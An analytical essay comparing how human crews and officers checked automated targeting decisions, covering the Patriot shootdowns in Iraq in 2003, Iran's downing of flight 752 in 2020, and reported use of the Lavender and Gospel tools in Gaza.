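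Cox offers a more specific explanation for the report of a descent. The computers first labelled the airliner track 4474, then changed it to 4131 and gave the old number to a distant American naval jet that was descending to its carrier. Cox writes that Rogers asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet but not the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link, but his finding concerns duplicate uses of 4131 and doesn't rule out that Rogers asked about 4474. His timeline also records an operator calling up track 4474 at 09:52, when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots, yet the crew later reported its speed as 445. That is close to the speed of track 4474, which makes Cox's account plausible, at least as one source of the confusion.

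Fogarty leaned toward stress. He brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. On this account, the report of a military code convinced the watchstander that the aircraft was an F-14, so he perceived the dive that an attacking F-14 would make. The noise of the guns and the violent turn can only have made this worse. The explanation is reasonable, but the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and were explaining errors already known from the tapes. Stress is also compatible with the mix-up over track numbers, since a tense crew expecting a dive would be less likely to question a report of one.

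The reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought accurate reports would probably not have changed the outcome, because an attacker could use a civilian code and still strike from 13,000 feet. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The sequence of events supports Crist's view. Rogers had held his fire at 20 miles while the altitude reports he received were still correct, and he decided to shoot 20 to 30 seconds after he began hearing that the aircraft was descending. The aircraft was also getting close by then, so he might have fired anyway. But if Crist is right, checking Lustig's display could have given Rogers a reason to keep waiting.

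## Air-defence crews in Iraq in 2003 and in Tehran in 2020

American Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 trusted computers that were wrong, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* had trusted one another's reports over the correct data on their consoles. Patriot missiles, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. In January 2020 an Iranian crew outside Tehran, whose launcher was badly misaligned, shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 and killed all 176 people on board. The US military appears to have disciplined nobody for its two shootdowns, while an Iranian court sentenced ten members of the armed forces to prison over flight 752.

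### A Tornado classified as a missile

Patriot has two modes, as Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon system with a human veto. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

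In Iraq the Army used Patriot against ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, the batteries had no general role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. These missiles home in on a radar's signal, so a Patriot crew is an obvious target for them when its radar is on.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a British board of inquiry's findings on the first shootdown. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March (22 March in London). It had just begun to descend and was at about 17,900 feet. The Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query asking the object to identify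 itself, got no answer and fired. Their missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

The Patriot computer had checked the Tornado's flight path and other characteristics, including its failure to answer the query, against stored criteria. These were very broad because they were based on the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a jet descending toward its base could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

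The query used identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ground unit transmits a coded signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its codes for Mode 1, which is unencrypted. The Tornado's IFF equipment was faulty, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested it before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it replied to any query during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. The board also counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure might well have disabled both modes.

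The Defense Science Board found that the Mode 4 identification system had performed very poorly in the war and that training exercises had already exposed the problem. An aircraft's failure to reply was therefore poor evidence that it was hostile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, friendly aircraft may have appeared on their radars millions of times, so even a one-in-a-million error could kill someone. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, but the Army had set up the software and drills for a heavy missile attack.

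The crew had about a minute to decide. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, and the British board found that the crew had followed them. It criticised the rules as not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. In practice, the crew could treat the symbol on the screen as an attack that justified firing.

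According to the board, the rule permitted the crew to fire but did not order them to, so a charge of disobedience was probably not the main risk of waiting. If the symbol was right, the missile could kill them and leave the ground troops they were protecting without cover. This was a severe form of the bind, but the target was an allied military aircraft, so the mistake mainly concerned the rules of engagement rather than the law that protects civilians.

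A delay would probably have saved the Tornado. The board thought the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but it did not publish an estimate of how long this would have taken. The new classification might have come within the minute the crew had, or just after it.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew and charged or disciplined no one, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command officials blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder. The British board agreed that the transponder was faulty but listed this as one of several causes, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the battery's isolation and the planning of air routes.

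### Launchers on standby

Two days after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, damaging its radar.

Commanders also wanted a chance to check targets before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby while the control system stayed in automatic mode. The computer could then keep tracking and classifying targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This gave people a veto, but it had a serious weakness, because making a launcher ready would fire it if the computer had already decided to engage.

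On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* after a mission near Karbala. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery also detected a missile and judged itself to be the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing Central Command's summary, reports that this made everyone more confident. The centre ordered two missiles launched, and they destroyed White's aircraft.

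Hawley, who read documents from the official inquiries, gives a different account of that order. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, said "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The supposed Iraqi missile was a false track produced by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

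Central Command says the operators mistook the jet itself for a missile, whereas Hawley says the jet was simply in the wrong place. The wording of the official summary partly supports Hawley's account of the order. According to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and violated the procedures for doing so, though this is a rewritten news story and so a weak source for exact words. If Hawley is also right about the interference, the two batteries' reports may have had the same cause, and their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

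On this account, the director was trying to leave a decision open but accidentally settled it. Commanders had added a human step to make the crews more careful, but it worked only if everyone remembered what the computer would do next.

An Army board recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general for not terminating the engagement after launch. Patriot allows this while the missile is in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and accused the board of hindsight. Time was certainly short. White's father said that the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son tried to evade them. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told the *Post* that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the board's recommendation seems not to have been followed. White's father, an Air Force veteran of Vietnam, did not want anyone punished.

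After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, required the batteries to ask permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask when a ballistic missile is coming, so the new rule in effect removed Patriot from the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017. They protected friendly aircraft but increased the risk to the troops below that nobody would fire in time.

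### What the Army had taught its crews

Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in the war (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how the branch had got into this situation. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), which summarises the study, describes a culture that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". The British board likewise found that the Army trained crews to trust Patriot. Their training covered generic threats, but too little about Iraq's own weapons or how to recognise a false alarm.

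Crews trained largely by rote, practising standard sequences until they could pass a test. They and their commanders took a pass as proof that they were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training. The Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts at the batteries and the battalion command centres. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had weakened.

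Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Engineers did not fully correct the problem, and the training courses did not cover it. There were also reports of near misses in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the automatic mode, but it had no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, an investigator told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened.

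Hawley concludes that an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew is in effect a fully automated one. An officer with the formal power to veto a shot can do little to fulfil his duty to check it if he has never learned when the computer is likely to be wrong. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley doubts that better training can fully solve the problem, because people are bad at watching a screen for hours and then taking over in a crisis.

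Hawley has some stake in this explanation, because the Army ignored his warning. But the British board and the Defense Science Board both reached similar conclusions about trust in the system. Hawley also avoids putting too much blame on the operators, and traces their errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The Army had gradually added automation over two decades without a matching change in how it trained the people who supervised it.

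The crews also had some reason for their trust. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine ballistic-missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. According to FlightGlobal, the battery that shot down the Tornado had engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. But success against ballistic missiles was weak evidence of how well the computer could recognise an anti-radiation missile. The Tornado was the only object that American crews shot down during the war in the belief that it was one.

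*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, puts more weight on how contractors and procurement officials developed the system. It attributes the Patriot malfunction to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the software and the contractors who wrote it, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. This is persuasive about the false alarm, since tighter criteria would have kept the system from classifying the Tornado as a missile, but less so about the decision to fire. A crew that knew how broad the criteria were might have waited a little longer, and a tactical director who understood automatic mode would have given a different order on 2 April.

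The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. It also added oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when they met situations they had not rehearsed.

### Forty-three seconds near Tehran

At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iran was retaliating for the US drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. It expected a counterattack and put its air defences on their highest alert. It stationed mobile launchers around Tehran but left the airspace over the capital open. The only precaution for departing airliners was that they needed military approval before starting their engines.

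One of the launchers was a Revolutionary Guards Tor M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radars and short-range missiles. It had been in position west of the city since about midnight. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) presents a Canadian forensic team's examination of the shootdown. It also sets out and criticises the final report by Iran's accident investigators.

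According to the Iranian investigators, the crew had not aligned the launcher properly, so its direction reading was wrong by 105 degrees. DW noted in 2020 that an interim Iranian report had put the error at 107 degrees. The airport lay to the southeast, but an airliner climbing away from it would have seemed to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq, and the crew was expecting an attack from there.

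Flight 752 took off at 06:12, about an hour late because the airline had unloaded baggage to reduce the aircraft's weight. It followed its approved route. At 06:13:56 the Tor operator detected it and classed it as a threat, apparently a cruise missile. According to Iran's account, he tried to report the target to his coordination centre at 06:14:19, but the message did not get through. He fired a missile 20 seconds later, at 06:14:39, without an answer, and a second one 30 seconds after that. The airliner crashed at 06:18:23.

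Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said on television that the operator had ten seconds to decide whether to shoot. The investigators' timeline shows 43 seconds between detection and launch. Hajizadeh may have been counting only the time after the call failed, but even that was 20 seconds. The operator still had little time to decide. At 250 metres a second, a plausible speed for a subsonic cruise missile, a missile would cover 12 kilometres, the lowest figure quoted for the Tor's range, in 48 seconds.

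Iranian procedure required the operator to contact the coordination centre to verify a target and get approval before firing. The Canadian team thought that Iran had probably delegated the power to approve shots to a lower level than usual that night, but very probably not to the launcher crew. It found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without permission.

### Canada's doubts about the Iranian account

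Canada's team accepted that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, and found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack. Its main objection was that Iran had blamed the operator and left out his superiors. The Iranian investigators had treated most military decisions as outside their remit. Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations, so it was not a neutral party, and it had no access to the launcher's recorders or to witnesses. But it had classified intelligence, and some of its objections are strong.

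The most important disagreement concerns when the launcher was switched on. According to the Iranian investigators, the crew moved it 100 metres at 04:54, which introduced the misalignment, and left it on standby until 06:07. If this is true, the misaligned launcher was operating for less than eight minutes before it fired, and the crew's superiors had little chance to notice the error. The Canadian team did not find it credible that a unit on the highest alert would spend more than an hour on standby, and noted that such a short move would not normally require realignment.

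The team thought the launcher had probably been operating for about six hours. Nine other airliners left the airport that morning before flight 752, four of them after the supposed move. If the operator had reported those flights to the coordination centre as procedure required, the directions he gave should have disagreed with the centre's own information. Someone should then have corrected the launcher or taken the operator off duty. This is an inference from how air-defence units normally work, because Iran has not released the records that could confirm it. If it is right, the operator's superiors had hours to prevent the mistake, although he himself had less than a minute.

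The account of the failed call is also in doubt. Hajizadeh suggested that the network was overloaded or jammed. The Canadian team saw no evidence of jamming and considered an overload more plausible, but it could not confirm that the operator had tried to call. The coordination centre's recordings reportedly contain no message from him, which is consistent with either a failed call or no attempt.

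Iran's conduct after the crash gave further reason for suspicion. Officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, and workers bulldozed the crash site before foreign investigators could examine it. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, accused senior officials of hiding behind "low-ranking scapegoats".

### The sentences

On 16 April 2023 a military court in Tehran sentenced ten members of the armed forces without publishing their names. The commander of the Tor unit received 13 years, of which ten are enforceable, and the others received one to three years, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran Court Issues Sentences Downing Ukraine Flight PS752* (2023). Two people who had helped to run the launcher got one year each, according to Persian Heritage's *Iran: Jail Terms for Those Behind Downing of Ukraine Flight*, a news story citing Mizan, the judiciary's news agency.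 The court therefore seems to have treated the commander, rather than whoever sat at the console, as the person who decided to fire, whereas the accident investigators had referred only to an "operator".

The commander's 13-year sentence consisted of three years for killing the passengers and ten for ignoring safety protocols, according to Aviación al Día's *Iran sentences 10 military personnel for downing Ukraine Airlines plane in 2020* (2023). The commander has to serve only the longer term. DW's *Iran jails 10 troops for downing Ukrainian airliner* (2023) describes the offence that carried ten years as defying orders. Either way, the court punished this offence more than three times as heavily as the killings.

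It is unclear which order the commander defied. Egypt Independent reported that the court found he had fired twice "contrary to the order of the command post", whereas the accident investigators had said that no reply from the coordination centre reached the launcher. Both findings can be true if the court meant a standing order to wait for approval, but if it meant that the command post had told him not to fire, the account of the failed call is wrong. The court also attributed the shooting to his "ignorance of the situation" and his mistaken belief that the target was hostile, according to *Iran Sentences 10 Military Members To Prison In 2020 Downing*, but it evidently did not consider an honest belief enough to excuse him.

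An open trial might have settled these questions. *Families Of Flight PS752 Victims Criticize Iran's Judiciary For 'Show Trial'* reports that the victims' families complained of closed sessions and called the proceedings a "show trial". Human Rights Watch said the trial lacked any transparency. Iran has offered each family $150,000 in compensation.

In July 2023 Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought a case against Iran at the International Court of Justice. They accused Iran of failing to prevent the shootdown or hold a fair and transparent prosecution. The four countries also complained to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. The agency's council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the court the following month.

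### What the crews could have checked

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had already made one check, the IFF query. They could also have asked someone with a better view of the sky. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, but they could radio a nearby battery, which had voice and data links to battalion headquarters and could relay the question. Asking would have taken a few seconds, but somebody would then have had to find the track and recognise it as one of two returning Tornados, and the answer might not have come back within the minute. The simplest check was to keep watching the track for as long as they dared, since a change in the flight path would probably have led the computer to correct its classification. The crew did not know this, and they had been trained to engage early.

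The Tor crew had less time but may have had better evidence. The misalignment affected only the aircraft's direction as the crew saw it. It should not have affected the readings of speed and vertical movement, and an airliner two minutes after take-off is climbing, which an incoming cruise missile would not normally do. The Canadian team did not know how clearly this launcher displayed altitude, so the climb may have been hard to see. Tor launchers also usually carry a camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. An IFF query might have been useless, because Russian military equipment and civilian transponders can operate on different frequencies.

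The operator could also have tried to call again. Others in the Iranian military had the information he needed, having cleared flight 752 to start its engines at 05:55, almost 19 minutes before he first detected it. A list of expected departures in the launcher would have been quick to check. After the first missile, he had another 30 seconds to look again, but by then it was probably too late, since the Iranian investigators found that the first missile had caused the crash.

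Both crews had poor communications with people who knew more than they did, but their rules differed. The Patriot crew could fire on its own authority if it believed it was under attack, so it could kill two allies without disobeying orders. The Tor crew's orders required it to wait, which favoured checking. Fear of punishment for disobedience is a poor explanation of why its operator fired, because it would have given him a good reason to hold fire. The pressure to shoot came from the apparent missile and the duty to defend the city, but without the operator's testimony, nobody can say which mattered more to him.

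The requirement for permission also helps to explain why the Iranian crew was punished and the Patriot crew was not, though there were other differences. The Tor crew was apparently responsible for aligning its own launcher, while the Patriot crew had not written the criteria that misled it. The Iranians had also killed 176 civilians, and several countries were pressing their government to hold someone responsible. But if the Patriot crew had needed approval and had fired without it, Central Command could not have found that the crew followed the rules. American crews have worked under a similar requirement since April 2003. If their link to the Air Force fails while a missile seems to be approaching, they must either hold their fire or shoot without permission, which is what the Iranian commander was imprisoned for.

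## Machine-generated target lists in Gaza

In the first weeks of Israel's war in Gaza in 2023, some intelligence officers reportedly took 20 seconds to approve a man as a target. These officers faced no incoming missile, unlike the air-defence crews in Iraq and near Tehran, who had about a minute or less to decide because they thought one was coming. The bomb often fell hours after the approval. The officers said they hurried because their superiors wanted more targets. They spoke anonymously, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects their main claims, but soldiers have since given other reporters similar accounts.

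### From a score to a strike

The war began after militants led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023 and took some 250 hostages. Two of the IDF's AI targeting-support tools became widely known during the air campaign that followed. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other sites as targets, while Lavender deals with people. In a December 2024 investigation, The Washington Post reported that the Gospel draws on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media. One of them looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former military officer said the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

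Lavender reportedly gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant raises the score, as does changing phones or addresses often. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, describe the method as positive-unlabelled learning. Such software learns from examples of known militants and from many other people whose status is unknown, then looks for people who resemble the known militants. Someone must decide how high a score makes a person a target, and a lower cut-off produces a longer list.

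Under the IDF's written procedure, an analyst examines each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The officers who spoke to journalists described a shorter process for junior militants. An officer briefly checked a name from Lavender, and tracking software called Where's Daddy? sent an alert when the man seemed to have entered his family's home. Officers then estimated how many civilians were in the house. If the number was within the permitted limit, the air force could bomb the house.

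*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even to kill the lowest-ranking fighters. Officers often made only a crude estimate of how many people were inside a building. They took the number who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of residents who seemed, from phone signals, to have left the neighbourhood. In November 2023 the IDF struck a house where 52 people were sheltering, according to two survivors, in an area where this formula would have suggested only a handful.

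### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, an article by Abraham presenting the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with these systems. According to the article, the software marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave sweeping approval to use the list. Officers no longer had to look at the underlying intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone, and their superiors in effect asked them to treat its output as an order.

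A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He felt that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked that the target was a man, which he could usually tell from a recording of the target's voice. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their armed wings, so a woman's voice meant that the software had probably made a mistake.

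This check could catch very few of the known errors. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and men who shared a militant's name. B. said most mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. A 20-second check that the target was male would not rule out any of these men, so it probably left the error rate close to 10 per cent.

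The true error rate may have been higher than 10 per cent. That figure came from one sample, and B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the score required for a strike. Lavender then began to mark more police and civil defence staff. A source who had worked with the data scientists said they had also trained the software on employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If one name in ten was wrong across the whole list, the software had marked about 3,700 people by mistake. The army did not bomb everyone on the list, so this figure is not an estimate of deaths.

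### The IDF's reply

The IDF denies that it used software in this way. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF also said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definition, and that commanders assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually. It completely rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

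A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes both systems as aids that direct an analyst to relevant information. The IDF says neither can be the sole basis for identifying a target, "regardless of how accurate they are". It argues that the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

Most of the IDF's account describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be partly true. An officer who approved a man as a target after 20 seconds was breaking standing orders if the written procedure was in force, but he was doing what his superiors wanted if they had told him to accept the list. The IDF told the Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

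It is hard to believe the IDF's claim, in its reply to the Guardian, that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final decision.

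### How far other evidence supports the officers

Both sides accept that the systems exist and that the IDF used them during the war. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), a legal analysis of the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said publicly that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 a day in 2021. The IDF also acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement after 7 October.

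The claim that checks were sometimes minimal rests on anonymous testimony, though several teams of reporters have gathered it. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. At least eight officers told it that verification varied between units, and three said that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm someone as a militant. The Post reported that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. One person told the Post that halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but that soldiers "sometimes cut all the work". Another said that at certain times soldiers only had to confirm that the target was male.

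The 20-second figure has weaker support because it comes mainly from B. The Post reports that vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours, and that in some cases soldiers did not corroborate the prediction at all. Perhaps 20 seconds was normal in B.'s operations room and unusual elsewhere. Some sources may also have spoken to more than one outlet, which would make the accounts less independent than they seem. The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, since describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel.

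More testimony has come out in 2026. The documentary *NAZA*, which opened in Venice in September, presents 24 anonymous military and intelligence whistleblowers. According to Prothom Alo's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza*, the IDF replied that nobody can verify their identities and that some of their claims concern strategy that junior soldiers would not know about. Abraham co-directed the film, so it adds witnesses but is not an independent test of his earlier reporting. A veteran recalled in Haaretz that the army had brought people with no intelligence background into its Targeting Directorate to look for "the most insignificant targets", according to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*.

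In a June 2026 paper on Lavender and humanitarian law, Woodcock, an international lawyer, and Rehak, a computer scientist, argue that using such software leads to systematic violations. Much of what they assume about the system comes from journalists' accounts, so their analysis is stronger on the law than on how often officers skipped checks.

### A demand for targets

In earlier wars the air force worked through a "target bank" of carefully researched people and places. This time it used up much of the bank within days, according to 11 officers and officials who spoke to the Times. Five officers said superiors encouraged many of their colleagues to propose a certain number of targets each day. B. said of the pressure, "They really shouted at us."

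Members of the targeting centre that used the Gospel also felt pressure to produce targets. *'A mass assassination factory'*, published by +972 Magazine in November 2023, quotes one of them as saying that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Another intelligence officer said that he had added about 1,200 names to the tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. His decision suggests that some officers had come to treat a high rate of strikes as part of the job.

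On 8 October the high command allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials called this a cap, but Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota. The command removed the limit two days later.

Politicians may have added to the pressure. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu* describes a cabinet meeting 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff said the military had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu allegedly asked why it had not hit 5,000. This needs better evidence, because TRT Haber is Turkey's state broadcaster and its article is a hostile, second-hand account of a later +972 report.

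Officers were under pressure to find targets before Lavender existed. A captain who served in the 2014 Gaza war told Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, that officers used quiet periods to ask "what else we can incriminate". He said people often cut corners because everyone wanted to take part. But in 2014 the army had to find targets largely by hand, and sources told +972 that the air force had run out of valuable ones after three weeks. With Lavender, an officer could get more names by lowering the cut-off.

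An officer in Gaza had to establish whether a suspected militant belonged to Hamas's armed wing and whether he was at home. The man's membership would rarely change overnight, so the officer could spend half an hour checking it, or return to it the next day, without losing him as a target. An air-defence crew, by contrast, has only until the missile arrives to decide. The man's location could change in minutes, so the officer needed to check it just before the strike.

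According to the officers, the army often rushed the check of a target's identity, then let hours pass between locating him and bombing him. One source recalled a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. In another case, the Times reported a seven-hour gap before a strike on a money changer, which missed him and killed two women. Given that gap, a longer check of his identity seems to have been a feasible precaution.

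The army had military reasons to hurry. Its leaders feared an invasion from Lebanon in the first days, and Hamas was firing rockets at Israeli towns. In an opinion piece summarised in Lebanon 24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟*, Amy Neustein adds that Israel needed to press Hamas to free the hostages while its allies were pushing it to shorten the war. She argues that relying only on human checks might have led the army to use less precise methods. These are reasons to want a fast campaign, but they do not show that officers had to approve any particular junior militant as a target within seconds.

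Some individual targets were more urgent. The Week's *Ethical concerns dominate Israel's expansive use of AI in Gaza* (2025) identifies the killing of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, as a prominent operation in which Israel used AI tools. A veteran told Haaretz that officers knew Biari was in a tunnel but not which building he was under, and that their superiors said he was "killing soldiers right now". They bombed several occupied buildings. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, estimates that the strike killed at least 125 other people. The officers' position was closer to that of an air-defence crew, because soldiers might have died while they waited. But they expected many civilian deaths when they approved the strike, so the main legal question was whether it was proportionate, and a longer check of Biari's identity would not have answered that.

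### Twenty seconds against thirty minutes

The effect of a longer check on the number of strikes would have depended on how many reviewers there were. The table compares the 20-second check B. described with a half-hour check, assuming each reviewer spends a full ten-hour shift checking targets.

| | 20 seconds each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Targets one reviewer can check in a shift | 1,800 | 20 |
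| Time to check 37,000 names | 206 hours | 18,500 hours |
| Time to check 15,000 targets | 83 hours | 7,500 hours |
| Reviewers needed for 429 targets a day | 1 | 22 |

The IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, about 429 a day. At 20 seconds each, one person could check a day's targets in less than two and a half hours. If the army had allowed only that much time for the longer check, the reviewer would have finished about five targets a day, and the bombing would almost have stopped.

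Twenty-two full-time reviewers, though, could have spent half an hour on every target without reducing the number struck, except by removing those that failed the check. At that pace, 100 reviewers could have checked all 37,000 names in under three weeks. Even at five hours a target, the longest check the Post mentions, 215 reviewers could have kept up with the daily rate. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock.

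These figures are rough. The 15,000 targets included buildings and people that the army had vetted before the war, few soldiers have the Arabic and training to check a target well, and many of the 300 also had other work. But the figures suggest that the army could have done a half-hour check if it had been willing to assign the staff or accept fewer strikes for a few weeks.

B.'s workday supports the same conclusion. If "dozens" meant 60 targets, he spent 20 minutes a day checking them. At half an hour each, he could have checked at most 20, and only by doing nothing else.

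One intelligence source defended the short check, telling Abraham that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and that the army had to accept the software's margin of error. If one name in ten was wrong and a half-hour check caught every mistake, a reviewer would have worked five hours, on average, to spare each person the software had wrongly marked, along with anyone who would have died in the same house. Real checks would miss some mistakes, so the actual time would be longer.

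### Officers who checked longer, objected or refused

Some units did check more thoroughly. Their officers told the Times that they would confirm someone as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his part in Hamas's armed wing. Several elite units also had more time to find a small number of senior figures. Neither the Times nor Abraham reports that anyone was punished for taking longer over a target. Dropping the requirement to check did not forbid officers to check, and an officer who took ten minutes may have risked little more than being shouted at by a superior and having a low count.

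Objections within the military had little effect. In November and December 2023, air force analysts urged their colleagues to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians before a strike. According to internal assessments that the Times reviewed, the military took little or no action for at least several weeks. American special operations officers warned the Israelis that their method of estimating civilian numbers was producing catastrophic errors.

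Three people told the Post that Unit 8200's commanders had removed several leaders they considered resistant to AI as part of a reorganisation. The removals may have discouraged others from raising doubts, but the dispute was about how to run an intelligence unit and did not involve anyone refusing to approve a strike.

The clearest refusal came from a reservist called David in the London Review of Books' *Kill Lists*. After 7 October he volunteered for a surveillance unit, which the army soon turned into a targeting unit. His commander wanted to show success to win military leaders' support for the unit's work, and David said people lowered their standards as a result. In 2024 he and 41 other reservists signed an open letter saying they would no longer serve in the war. The letter called for a deal to free the hostages and did not mention civilian deaths, although David condemned the bombing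 when interviewed. He refused further service after months of work, rather than stopping a particular strike. The article describes no punishment.

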